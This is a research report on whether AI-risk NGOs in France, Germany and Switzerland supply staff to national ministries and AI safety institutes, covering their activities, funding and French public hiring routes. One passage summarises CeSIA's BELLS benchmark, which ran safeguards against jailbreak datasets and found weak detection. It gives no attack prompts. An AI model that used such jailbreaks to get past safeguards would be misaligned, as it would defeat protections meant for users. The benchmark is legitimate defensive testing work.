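# National AI risk NGOs in France, Germany and Switzerland as a source of staff for national ministries

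## The organisations, the ministries and what would count as a feeder

A national AI risk NGO is a non-profit organisation that works on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and mainly addresses one country's government. These risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with building biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. At least four such organisations, all small, work in France, Germany and Switzerland. They write briefings and reports, run workshops and talk to officials. As a by-product, they may also teach the subject to people who then take that knowledge into a ministry or a state testing institute. It is hard to say whether this happens, or how often, partly because the states themselves came to the subject late. France opened its national institute for AI evaluation in January 2025, and Germany decided to create one only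 in June 2026.

### Four organisations

In Paris, CeSIA (the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or French Center for AI Safety) has combined teaching, technical research, public outreach and policy advice since its founding in March 2024. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA says it aims to help replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. The GPAI Policy Lab is based in Puteaux, just outside Paris. makesense's *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab*, a page on a jobs site, describes it as a non-profit that specialises in the security and international coordination problems of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks).

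The KIRA Center in Berlin is a think tank that explains advanced AI to politicians and the public. Its entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists three projects: rules for general-purpose AI in European law, a German AI security institute, and more computing capacity in Germany. Pour Demain works on AI safety, biosecurity and international cooperation from offices in Bern, Berlin and Brussels, according to its 2024 recruitment form, *Operations Lead*.

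Many other European groups direct their arguments at Brussels. In *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, for example, the Centre for Future Generations urges the European Commission to pool money and talent in one EU-wide initiative. A group's location is a poor guide to whether it focuses on national policy. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is based in Geneva, but it works on AI diplomacy between states and teaches diplomats as well as civil servants, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. SaferAI is a borderline case because its head of policy deals with French, European and international policymakers, according to her OECD biography, *Chloé Touzet*.

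The four organisations do not work only at national level either. CeSIA's executive director divides its work into French, European and international tracks in his CV (Segerie, 2026). KIRA's director was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*. Pour Demain fits the "national" label least well. The OECD biography of its AI lead, *David Marti*, describes it as a Swiss think tank, while Weblaw's *David Marti* and its own advertising describe it as European. "Mainly national" is therefore a matter of degree, and some people who leave these organisations for public service may well go to Brussels rather than to a national ministry.

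### Why national governments matter beside the EU

The EU's AI Act applies in France and Germany, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. An NGO could reasonably conclude that all the important posts are in Brussels.

The main reason they are not is national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. They add that the Act defines "systemic risk" by its impact on the EU market and by harms that spread across the value chain, not by any single country's exposure. A weakness specific to German infrastructure might therefore matter a great deal to the German government and still fall outside that definition. In France, President Emmanuel Macron held a defence council devoted entirely to AI on 14 October 2026,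 according to Loupia (2026) in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. The president and senior ministers settle military and security questions at these councils.

National ministries also help to write European rules, because governments negotiate and vote on EU laws in the Council. Someone who wants to change a European law can therefore start with officials at home. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, KIRA, for example, argued for extending the AI Act to general-purpose AI and, after negotiators agreed a text in December 2023, urged the German government to approve it in the Council. France's position also mattered, and CeSIA recalls that the French government had significant reservations about the Act during the negotiations.

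National authorities do part of the enforcement of EU law. In Germany, the central authority for the AI Act is the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but Pralle and colleagues note that BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers over their makers when BNetzA's own market surveillance requires it. An official in a national agency can therefore start a European procedure.

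Switzerland is outside the EU and has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, ordered a bill to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, with a draft due for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* lists the bill's main subjects as transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Severe risks from the most advanced models are not on that list. An AI risk specialist in Bern would probably have to add them to a job designed for other work.

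### AI safety institutes and other possible employers

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks, usually without regulatory powers. It first needs access to a model, ideally before public release, and the company decides whether to grant it. Evaluators then often remove some of the model's safeguards and give it tools or an internet connection, because ordinary restrictions may hide some of what the model can do. They look for dangerous capabilities and report their findings to the government and the developer.

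Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, observes that AI security institutes cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. He also sees a conflict of interest, since an institute that criticises a company too sharply may lose access to its next model. The lack of powers does have an advantage, because companies may speak more freely to a scientific body than to a regulator. Pralle and colleagues therefore want a clear separation between the German institute and the enforcement work of the two agencies that now form its core.

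France's institute, INESIA, groups four existing bodies and is not a new employer. The defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead it jointly. LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and one of the four, describes three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The members also do their own AI work. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* collects the cybersecurity agency's guidance on AI, and the computer science institute Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

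Germany's institute, DE-AISI, also began by relying on the capacity of other bodies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety more broadly, including concerns about loss of control, according to the city's business promotion site Invest in Berlin. DE-AISI's permanent legal form is still undecided. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has a separate institute with a very similar name, which DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* presents as a research institute for safe AI engineering and attack-proof systems. A careless reader of CVs could easily confuse the two.

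Switzerland does not appear in Wählisch's list of countries with comparable institutes, and the Federal Chancellery's overview of responsible offices includes no such institute. The table below lists the bodies in each country whose tasks would give them a use for AI risk specialists. Being listed is not evidence that a body has a vacancy.

| Country | Body | Work on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
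| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) | Leads INESIA jointly with the DGE | LNE |
| France | Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), economy ministry | Leads INESIA jointly with the SGDSN | LNE |
| France | ANSSI, cybersecurity agency | INESIA member; security guidance for AI systems | ANSSI |
| France | Inria, computer science research institute | INESIA member; research programme on AI evaluation | LaLIST |
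| France | LNE, metrology and testing laboratory | INESIA member; more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems | LNE |
| France | PEReN, centre for digital regulation expertise | INESIA member | LNE |
| Germany | Digital ministry, interior ministry and Chancellery | Took part in the choice of DE-AISI's first seat | Pralle and colleagues |
| Germany | BSI, information security office | Cybersecurity side of DE-AISI | Invest in Berlin |
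| Germany | BNetzA, network agency | Safety side of DE-AISI; central AI Act authority | Pralle and colleagues |
| Germany | German Aerospace Center (DLR) | Research on safe and secure AI, outside DE-AISI | DLR |
| Switzerland | Federal Office of Justice | Drafts the AI bill | Swiss Federal Chancellery |
| Switzerland | Federal Office of Communications | Plans non-binding measures | Swiss Federal Chancellery |
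| Switzerland | Directorate of International Law | International AI rules | Swiss Federal Chancellery |
| Switzerland | Data Science Competence Center, statistical office | Data science services for the administration | Swiss Federal Chancellery |
| Switzerland | Digital Transformation and ICT Steering, Federal Chancellery | Contact point for the administration's AI network | Swiss Federal Chancellery |

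### What would count as a feeder

A feeder is an organisation whose staff regularly go on to government posts, partly because of what they learned there. An NGO meets this definition if more than one or two of its staff have moved to government over the years, and if their work at the NGO helped them to get their government posts or to do them well.

Repetition is a difficult test to apply to organisations this small. If one person a year leaves a team of seven and one leaver in three joins the state, the organisation would deserve to be called a feeder, yet it would produce only one move every three years. CeSIA is less than three years old, so an empty record or a single well-known case would be only weak evidence of whether it is a feeder.

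Showing that the NGO contributed to the move is harder still, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without the NGO job. The case would be stronger if the state's job advert asked for experience that the candidate could have gained only at the NGO, or if the person had applied for similar posts earlier and failed. A move into a unit that evaluates AI models is also stronger evidence that the NGO's teaching helped than a move into a general administrative job, which the person might have got with a good degree alone.

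Three other patterns can be mistaken for a feeder. In the first, an official leaves the state for an NGO. The head of the GPAI Policy Lab worked earlier in a prefect's office and at the Gendarmerie's research centre, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*, and the AI lead at Pour Demain came to the field after a job at a Swiss federal office. Such careers show contact between the state and NGOs, but they fail the test of direction because the knowledge moves from the state to the NGO.

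Some NGO staff advise the state without leaving their organisations. CeSIA has advised the French government on setting up its AI evaluation body. In 2022 Pour Demain helped to run a workshop for Swiss members of parliament, civil servants and researchers, which led to *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, a proposal by Reatch and Pour Demain for tracking AI in Switzerland. KIRA sent the German government *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025), an article calling for a national institute, fifteen months before the government decided to create one. None of this work put an NGO employee on the public payroll. Segerie's case is especially easy to misclassify, because he is an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office until 2028 while he continues to run CeSIA.

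Outside advice may reduce the need for a feeder, since a government that can call in experts has less reason to employ them. France gets such advice in several ways. Macron invited practitioners, researchers and industrialists to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée on 9 November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). A co-founder of the non-profit AI Forensics sat on a commission on generative AI that had staff from CIANum, a state advisory council on digital policy. ANSSI invited bids for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026).

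The last pattern, in which people would have entered government anyway, is the most likely to mislead because it passes the tests of direction and repetition. CeSIA's head of policy studied at Sciences Po in Paris, a traditional school for French officials, and had already spent time at the economy ministry, according to his OECD biography, *Charles Martinet*. If someone with that background later joined a ministry, the NGO years might have changed little beyond the policy area they worked on. That could still be valuable, but it would show only that the NGO is a place where future officials specialise, not that it supplies the state with people it would otherwise lack.

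### What evidence exists

No systematic count of moves from these NGOs into the three governments has come to light. The available evidence is scattered across documents written for other purposes, each with its own gaps.

Team pages list an organisation's current staff. Organisations usually remove people who leave and don't record where they went. CVs and published biographies give the order of someone's jobs, which is enough to tell whether they moved from an NGO to a ministry or the other way. However, people choose what to include in them and seldom explain why an employer hired them.

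Lobby registers are more formal. KIRA's entry in the German register names its three lobbyists and notes that one of them worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. An entry can include public posts that lobbyists held earlier but not those they take up after they stop lobbying, so it can show moves out of the state but not into it.

The French register has wider gaps, so a French NGO's absence from it would prove very little. France's highest administrative court ruled in October 2024 that think tanks do not count as lobbyists simply because they are think tanks. According to *La représentation d'intérêts en France*, a review of the system by the law firm CMS, the supervising authority must now examine each think tank's funding, governance and working conditions. Registration also requires that one person in the organisation spend more than half their time on lobbying over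 six months, or make at least ten contacts with public officials in a year. Even when an organisation is registered, a contact made in January 2026 appears only in March 2027.

Job adverts help in assessing contribution because they show what an employer expects a recruit to know already. CeSIA wanted its head of policy analysis to have management experience and, ideally, a record of solid work on AI policy or safety. At that level the NGO was looking for expertise more than offering to teach it, so any training effect is more likely among its junior staff. Adverts do not show who got the job or where that person went next.

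These gaps make moves from the state to an NGO easier to find than moves in the other direction. NGOs tend to publish biographies that mention an employee's time in government, while ministries rarely publish anything about staff below the senior ranks. If the record shows more moves from the state to NGOs, that may partly reflect this difference in what they publish.

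## What the jobs in these organisations teach

The four organisations describe their work in some detail in job adverts, funding requests and register entries, which show roughly what an employee would learn. These descriptions call for some caution, because the organisations were often trying to attract donors or recruits, and they name a project far more readily than they say who did the routine work on it.

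### CeSIA

CeSIA's teaching predates the organisation. Its director, Segerie, ran the AI safety unit of another Paris group, EffiSciences, from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 he started a university course, the Turing Seminar, and a ten-day bootcamp, ML4Good. The course runs at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris and in a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. Its material was developed into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, which more than 1,000 students have used. The bootcamp covers technical AI safety and AI governance, and organisers have repeated it more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere.

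Someone who joins CeSIA today may never teach at a bootcamp, because in 2024 CeSIA was handing the ML4Good bootcamps over to a separate organisation with its own director and a target of ten a year.

By late 2024 CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and a number of volunteers. Segerie puts the team at seven in 2026. The two figures may count people differently, but the organisation has hardly grown. It has relied on charitable grants from funders such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, some for general running costs and others for a single project. We found no figure for its total budget. Project grants tend to pay for a person only while the project lasts, which may be one reason CeSIA uses fellows and contract researchers as well as employees.

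CeSIA's main technical project in 2024 was BELLS, a benchmark that tests safeguards rather than language models themselves. Safeguards are separate systems that developers often put around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers. The researchers ran existing safeguards on several datasets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Every safeguard did badly on at least one dataset, with detection rates falling below 34.2%. Someone who works on such a project learns to build a test, run it on other people's software and judge what a low score means, all of which an AI safety institute needs its staff to do.

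The policy work is mostly writing and bringing people together. CeSIA contributed to all three drafting rounds of the EU's Code of Practice, and Segerie reports that some of its recommendations went into the final draft word for word. It also held round tables with companies such as Mistral AI and with French public bodies, including ANSSI, LNE and the data protection authority, CNIL. A junior employee on a project like this would presumably prepare the background paper, take notes and turn them into recommendations.

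In May 2026 CeSIA advertised for a head of policy analysis, a head of communications and an operations associate to assist the leadership. Only the head of policy analysis would spend most of the week on AI policy itself. For that post, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site for work on large global problems, lists tasks including private memos for members of parliament, closed-door briefings in ministries and parliamentary hearings, with pay of €55,000 to €70,000 a year before tax. An AI system wrote the board's summary, but CeSIA's own advert also mentions private briefings for decision-makers. The communications job, as listed on the board, centred on tasks such as crisis communications and press work for French and European media. In August the board listed the policy post again, at €60,000 to €80,000, so CeSIA may have failed to fill it in the spring.

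The head of policy analysis also manages fellows, contract researchers and junior analysts, coaches them and edits their drafts. This is the clearest sign of on-the-job training at any of the four organisations. A fellow might write a memo on a new EU guideline and get it back with corrections before the final version goes to a member of parliament. Neither the number of fellows nor the length of their stay is public, so it is hard to estimate how many people a year learn the work this way.

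### The GPAI Policy Lab

Much less is known about the GPAI Policy Lab. Tom David co-founded it and is its chief executive. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Lab studies the safety and loss-of-control risks of the most advanced models, ways to verify those risks, and how states could coordinate their response. Its profile on the jobs site makesense gives no staff numbers, and no budget figure has been found.

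The best description of David's working life is his 2024 application for six months' salary for two collaborators before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. A colleague posted it for him on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. David wanted a small team so that he could answer more requests, write more articles and stop missing opportunities for lack of time. He did not say who had made the requests. They could have come from journalists, researchers or companies, so they do not show that French officials were asking for more help than he could give. The application does not mention the GPAI Policy Lab. The Lab may have grown out of the small team he wanted to hire, but nothing on record connects the two.

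The request does show the kind of work the collaborators would have joined. David had contributed to technical notes for decision-makers, including several for Institut Montaigne, a French think tank where he was a policy officer. One note proposed a French AI authority, and David says it led to the creation of a French AI safety institute. He wrote this before France announced INESIA in January 2025, so he presumably meant the plans for such a body. His claim is hard to check, and as an applicant for funding he had an incentive to make it.

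David also sat on the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and he organised discussions with researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. He has since joined the EU's scientific panel on AI as an appointed expert. A junior employee of his could learn to explain a technical risk in a short note and could see up close how standards and expert committees work. How much of this work he delegates is unknown. The 2024 budget covered two people for half a year, which is enough time to learn to write such a note but probably not to become known to the officials who read it.

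### KIRA

Of the four organisations, only KIRA has public figures on both staff and money, because it has been in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister) since January 2024. The figures below come from its register entries of December 2025 and June 2026. The register gives financial amounts only as ranges.

| KIRA | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on interest representation (full-time equivalents) | 1.20 | 2.25 |
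| Spending on interest representation | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Total donations | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| Largest donor | Reinhard Wiesemann, €50,001–60,000 | GTR Foundation, €110,001–120,000 |

A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, or two people working half time. The register's figure covers only interest representation, meaning attempts to influence parliament or the federal government. Someone who spent the year on research or public events might not be included. KIRA's total staff could therefore be larger than 2.25, and the rise from 1.20 might partly reflect existing staff spending more time on lobbying.

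KIRA's budget limits how much it can pay and how many people it can employ. If all its 2025 spending on interest representation had gone on staff, that would have been about €49,000 to €53,000 per full-time equivalent, including the employer's social contributions. At the salary CeSIA offered its head of policy analysis in May 2026, all of KIRA's 2025 donations would pay for two or three people. KIRA received no public grant above €10,000, and roughly two thirds of its donations came from a single foundation, so a junior post there would depend heavily on that foundation continuing to give.

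The Lobbyregister also shows that KIRA staff sent the government a 31-page study on computing capacity for AI in September 2025, in response to a public consultation by the digital ministry. They estimated how demand would develop over the next few years and used this to work out proposals, such as concentrating political responsibility in fewer hands, speeding up planning and building permits, and improving the IT security of data centres. The study went to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and five ministries. KIRA staff had to deal with the federal building code and with which ministry was responsible for what, so the work was fairly close to what an official in the digital ministry would do.

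Fox and Leicht's article on a German institute was much shorter, at three pages. KIRA sent it to the Chancellery and three ministries on the day it appeared in *Tagesspiegel Background*, a specialist news service. Writing at that length teaches a different skill, because authors have to choose one argument and leave out the rest.

Both kinds of product seem to come from experienced people. According to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*, Fox is KIRA's European AI policy lead, co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report* and advises European governments. KIRA's founder, Daniel Privitera, is a lead writer of the same report, according to AIDAQ. No advert for a junior post or fellowship at KIRA was found. With so few staff, KIRA probably has little room for beginners, and its jobs mainly teach how the federal government works on AI.

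### Pour Demain

One of Pour Demain's early projects in Switzerland was a 2022 workshop on AI monitoring. Participants discussed whether the federal government should systematically track what AI systems can do and where people use them. Reatch and Pour Demain turned the discussion into a proposal with two pilot projects.

The first pilot would cover critical infrastructure, starting with one application in one sector. The organisers suggested image recognition in hospitals. A team would use publications, patents and surveys to find out how many hospitals in a sample used it. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors would commission the work, and an existing team in the administration or a university laboratory would carry it out. The second pilot would examine which other areas needed monitoring and how to monitor them. To write a proposal like this,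 staff have to find out which office has the mandate, what data it already holds and who could do the work.

A year later Pour Demain collected some evidence of this kind itself by interviewing experts from 38 organisations in the energy and health sectors about their use of AI. According to its report, *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, the interviewees expected benefits such as better care and a more reliable power grid. They were unsure who would be liable for automated decisions, and said AI lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that are common for other technologies in their industries. Four people wrote the report, which is listed among the publications in Weblaw's *David Marti*. A junior researcher on such a study would learn to find the right people in a hospital or power company, interview them and compare their answers. That is useful preparation for an office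 that has to regulate these sectors, although it has little to do with the most advanced models.

Since then much of the work has moved to Brussels. In August 2026 Pour Demain advertised for a managing director to expand its European arm from five staff to more than ten, across Brussels and Switzerland. The advert lists five achievements, of which only one concerns Switzerland. It covers contacts with parliament and the federal administration, and help with the agenda of the Swiss AI Summit in 2027. The others include proposals for the EU's Code of Practice and a framework for "glass-box" evaluations, which would give outside testers deeper access to a model than black-box tests allow.

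Pour Demain as a whole planned to grow to more than 15 people in early 2026, with separate legal entities in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, according to its *Operations Specialist* advert. Some of those people work on development cooperation instead of AI. Biosecurity, one of the three subjects Pour Demain listed in 2024, does not appear in the 2026 adverts. It is unclear how many AI posts there are in Bern. No total budget has come to light, though Pour Demain mentions grants from large institutional funders.

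The tasks in Pour Demain's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* confirm the shift to Brussels. An advisor on the policy track meets the EU's AI Office, the Commission and the Parliament, and drafts position papers and responses to consultations. The research track covers standards, incident reporting and access for evaluators. Pour Demain asks applicants for either track to have professional experience in AI safety or governance already. It also has a separate lead for EU AI policy, according to the OECD biography *Jimmy Farrell*. A new advisor would get better at Brussels policy work but would get to know Bern mainly through colleagues.

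### How the work compares with a ministry desk officer's

A desk officer does a ministry's day-to-day work on one subject. The details differ between Paris, Berlin and Bern, but the job usually includes briefing the minister, agreeing positions with other departments and helping to draft laws. In security policy, it may also include handling classified files.

Briefing is the skill that transfers best to a ministry. Staff at all four organisations explain a technical subject to people who have little time and no technical training, as officials must. But an NGO author usually chooses the subject and openly argues for one answer. A desk officer has to write about whatever the minister must decide that week, report other ministries' objections fairly and recommend something the government can defend, even when the officer would have preferred another policy. NGOs have little reason to teach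 this, though an advocate can learn it.

NGO jobs teach only part of the coordination that ministry work requires. Staff practise bringing together people who disagree, as CeSIA did at its round tables and Pour Demain at its workshop, and they learn which official deals with which question. But participants in a round table don't have to agree to anything, whereas coordination within government is meant to produce agreement. On AI regulation in Switzerland, for example, the justice department has to work with the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, among others, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*. Each department has its own responsibilities to protect. A former NGO employee would know many of the people involved but would never have had to defend a department's position against them.

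These organisations come closest to drafting law in their work on the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. CeSIA and Pour Demain commented on others' drafts, and KIRA's director was a vice-chair for one chapter. This work teaches people to argue over single words and to see how a company might exploit a vague one. A ministry's drafter must also fit a new provision into existing national law, estimate what it will cost and satisfy the government's lawyers. NGO papers seldom go that far. The Swiss monitoring proposal, for instance, has three sentences on the legal basis, which state that existing mandates are enough for pilot projects and that broader monitoring may need legislation.

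The clearest gap is experience with classified work. NGO staff rely mainly on public sources and what companies and officials choose to tell them, while officials who deal with national security may see intelligence reports and confidential results of model tests. KIRA recommended that a German institute should eventually have access to classified material. David comes closest to working in this area, since the French Defence Innovation Agency and the military cyber command, COMCYBER, have recognised his work. But such recognition is not a security clearance, and there is no sign that a job at the Lab leads to one.

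ANSSI has advertised for a junior policy officer to monitor new topics in cybersecurity, help run working groups on technological change, help develop public policies and put them into practice, and design tools to track how well they work. Someone from CeSIA or KIRA would have done the first task many times and something like the second. They would have had less practice with the rest, because an NGO can move on once the government adopts its proposal, while an official has to make the policy work for years afterwards.

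A technical post in an AI safety institute would be an easier move. A researcher who helped build BELLS has already done similar work on models and safeguards on a smaller scale, and would have less to learn about ministerial procedure. Of the four organisations, only CeSIA has documented technical work of this kind, though David co-founded a separate company, PRISM Eval, to evaluate the safety of advanced models.

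CeSIA considers ten days enough for able people to enter the field and start doing something useful. If that is right, a ministry could send its own officials on a course and would not need to recruit from an NGO. An official who already knows the procedures, the law and the people may need only the basics about AI, which are the quickest part to teach. This argument against recruiting from NGOs is weaker for posts that require judgement about disputed evidence, such as whether a model's test results justify a warning to the government. A few years at CeSIA or KIRA might teach that judgement, but a ten-day course hardly can. The value of these NGOs as a source of staff therefore depends a good deal on how many such posts each state has.

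### Training for the field at large

None of the four appears to run a programme meant to place people in national government. CeSIA does by far the most training, but for a much wider audience. In 2024 it said its university courses and bootcamps were meant to educate the next generation of AI researchers. Segerie writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He names six employers where former participants now work: the EU's AI Office, Mistral, the GPAI Policy Lab and three other organisations in the AI field. None is a national ministry, but he was choosing examples for a CV, so other participants may well have joined one. Most of the people who came through these programmes were also probably students or bootcamp participants who never worked for CeSIA, so even if many had joined government, that would be little evidence of what its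 jobs teach.

The list suggests that the demand is in Brussels, where the only public body among the six employers is based. Pour Demain has also campaigned for public posts there. It published a report on the funding and staffing of the AI Office, and it says this work contributed to a hiring round for more than 40 posts.

The other organisations train people only by employing them. Pour Demain offered its operations specialist a training budget, and CeSIA's job board listing in May described the policy post as a chance to build skills and "career capital", meaning experience that helps with later jobs. Neither mentioned government as the next step, which is unsurprising, since a team of five or seven that spends a year training an analyst has good reason to want to keep them.

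In Switzerland, the Fondation Bourses politique et science (2026), a foundation with no special focus on AI, advertised only two 12-month fellowships in its placement programme, both starting on 1 September 2026. The fellows work in the parliamentary services in Bern at 80 to 100% of full time, so they learn the procedures on the job from their first day. The placement is in parliament rather than a ministry, but it gives them a year of inside experience that none of the four NGOs can offer.

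## How the French state hires for AI safety work

INESIA, France's AI safety institute, employs nobody directly. An analyst at CeSIA or the GPAI Policy Lab who wants to do similar work for the French state therefore has to find a vacancy at one of the bodies that steer INESIA or belong to it, and those bodies mostly recruit for other work.

### INESIA as an employer

INESIA's two steering bodies are the SGDSN, which assists the prime minister on defence and national security, and the DGE, which handles industrial policy and digital regulation at the economy ministry. Inria had already been working with the other three members, ANSSI, LNE and PEReN, for more than a year when the government launched the institute on 31 January 2025, according to Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). In it, Fabien Le Voyer, the head of Inria's AI programme, explains that INESIA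 has no legal personality and that the launch created no new entity. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, describes INESIA in the same way.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign employment contracts. Everyone who works on an INESIA project must be on another body's payroll, usually that of one of its four members. The employer writes the job advert, chooses the candidate, applies its own pay rules and decides whether the post needs a security clearance. It also has much work unrelated to INESIA, so it will probably prefer a recruit who can help with that too.

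In practice there are fewer separate employers than names on the list. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN. PEReN answers to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, but the DGE manages its administration and budget and is listed as the employer in its job adverts. The two steering bodies, the SGDSN and the DGE, are therefore closely involved in hiring at two of the four members. Inria and LNE recruit for themselves.

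INESIA also covers more than an NGO specialist might expect. Le Voyer says that, unlike foreign AI safety institutes, it deals with the whole range of systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, not only generative or advanced models. Its members are to develop measurements and test procedures for qualities such as reliability, robustness and transparency. Someone who has spent three years on loss of control would be useful for the work on advanced models, but much of the rest is closer to product testing.

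We found no total for the staff working on INESIA projects. The closest figure is for one member, LNE, which says in an undated advert for an engineer to test robots that its AI evaluation and cybersecurity team has about fifteen engineers and PhDs. That team also tests medical devices and self-driving vehicles, so the number working on advanced models is presumably smaller. We also found no roadmap for INESIA. Neither Inria nor LNE mentions a formal role for non-profits in its description of the institute, which is weak evidence that none exists. Le Voyer wants to involve "the entire national scientific community", but he seems to mean universities and public laboratories.

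### Permanent posts

The traditional way into the French state is the concours, the competitive examination for permanent civil servants. Successful candidates join a corps, a group of civil servants who share rules on grades and pay. Outsiders with the right diploma can sit an external concours, and some of these now lead to jobs with AI in the title. Inserm's *Chargé de mission IA Junior (F/H)* (2026), for example, describes a junior AI post in the health research institute's IT department. Inserm was filling it through an external concours for research engineers, a corps that also exists at Inria. The department modernises Inserm's own digital services, so the successful candidate would do little work on AI risk.

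The state's most prestigious engineers belong to technical corps such as the Corps des mines, which recruits mainly from the École polytechnique and a few other elite schools. Working at an NGO does little to help someone get in, because the corps usually select people at the end of their studies. But members can take leave to work elsewhere, so one could spend two years at CeSIA and then return to a ministry. This would look like a move from an NGO to the state, even though the person had been a civil servant all along.

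Citizens of France and other EU countries can generally sit a concours, but the state reserves posts tied to national sovereignty for French nationals. This restriction may also apply to contract staff. The data protection authority, CNIL, has described a permanent contract post in AI as an "emploi de souveraineté" (sovereignty post). CNIL is not a member of INESIA, and the DGE, PEReN and ANSSI adverts discussed below state no nationality condition. Foreign applicants would still need to ask whether one applies before applying, particularly at ANSSI.

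Some vacancies are closed to outsiders. Inserm, for example, advertised a post for a Python and AI developer to existing civil servants but not to contract staff. An NGO employee could be unable to apply for such a job even if they were the best-qualified person for it.

### Contract posts

Contract agents work for the state without civil servant status and do not have to pass a concours (competitive entrance exam). Contract work is the most promising route for NGO staff, and several of the bodies behind INESIA have hired this way.

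DGE's *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle-MICIA-2 H/F* (2025) describes the post closest to an NGO analyst's work, that of deputy to the official who coordinates AI strategy across ministries. The deputy would write technical notes, help answer questions from parliament and the national audit office, work with the European Commission and other governments, and help plan the use of AI in industry and public services. Much of the job would be administrative, such as tracking contracts and spending under a strategy with €1.5 billion to invest.

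PEReN recruits mainly technical people. Its *Directeur (trice) de Projets* (2025) is an advert for someone to lead its research and ethics work, which meant running projects with universities, checking algorithms for discrimination and sometimes reproducing published evaluations of AI models. Its *CHEF(FE) DE PROJET* (2025) is an advert for an experienced data scientist to investigate how platforms' algorithms and AI systems behave. The same person might analyse a new European rule, neutrally assess technical arguments from platforms or lobbies, and explain the results to ministers or members of parliament.

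ANSSI opened a junior cybersecurity policy officer job to civil servants, contract staff and members of the armed forces. The job did not centre on AI, but its tasks resemble some of an NGO analyst's. According to ANSSI's *Chargé de mission affaires politique transverse junior F/H*, applicants would have an interview and possibly technical tests, then go through security clearance.

Inria also hires at research engineer level for work other than coding. Its *Cheffe / Chef de projet du Centre d'expertise de Paris* advertises for a project manager for international cooperation on AI, with a background in data science, engineering or the social sciences. The manager would run a network of experts from government, science, industry and civil society, follow international initiatives, and turn some of them into projects. Inria classed the post at the level of its study and research engineers but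 offered a fixed-term contract, so the recruit would do a research engineer's job without joining the corps.

| Post | Education | Experience | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGE, deputy to the AI coordinator | Master's | Experienced | Length not stated |
| PEReN, research and ethics lead | Doctorate | Experienced, with significant academic research | Length not stated |
| PEReN, data scientist and project lead | Not stated | At least 2 years | 36 months |
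| ANSSI, junior policy officer | Master's or engineering degree, focused on security and defence | 0 to 2 years | Length not stated |
| Inria, project manager | Doctorate, or master's with enough experience | 5 to 12 years | Fixed-term, renewable |

Whether someone from CeSIA or the GPAI Policy Lab would qualify depends on what they did there, and neither organisation publishes detailed profiles of its analysts. An experienced policy analyst would probably meet the DGE's formal requirements, which were training or work experience in AI or a related digital field, proven drafting skills and fluent English. They would be weakest in experience with public money, since following a state investment programme is very different from managing a charitable grant. They might also hesitate to take a job whose main purpose was to develop the French AI industry. The DGE warned that the post's scope, and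 even its existence, could change within six months while the government reconsidered how to run its AI strategy.

The data scientist job at PEReN looks like the best match for CeSIA's technical staff, since two years on BELLS would be directly relevant experience. PEReN also expects project leads to know the law on data and digital regulation, which they might have learned through CeSIA's policy work. The research and ethics post requires a doctorate, which rules out most analysts. It also requires Python and data science skills, which a policy analyst with a doctorate in law or political science would lack.

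A recruit from the GPAI Policy Lab might have a slight advantage over one from CeSIA for ANSSI's junior post, because the Lab specialises in security and international coordination. But ANSSI wanted people who already knew cybersecurity regulation and had done a first job or internship in the administration or in cybersecurity. Two years of writing about advanced AI would meet only part of those requirements. The Inria project manager works with experts from different fields, much as CeSIA does at its round tables. But few people can have gained the required five years' experience at organisations this young.

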